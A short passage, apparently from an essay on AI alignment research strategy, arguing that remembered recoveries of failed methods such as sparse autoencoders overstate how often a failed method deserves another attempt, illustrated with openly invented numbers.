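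These three cases can show how people misread early failures, but not how often a failed method deserves another chance. To estimate that fairly, someone would have to list every alignment method that received a prominent negative result in, say, 2022, and check five years later what had become of each one, including those that nobody mentions any more. Nobody seems to have done this.

The difference affects decisions like the one about SAEs. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the first team should stay and attempt a repair only if its chance of success was above 15 percent. A team would leave if it relied on the true recovery rate of 10 percent, but stay if it relied on the 64 percent it remembered. Relying on the remembered rate would lead it to make the same choice for nearly every failed method.
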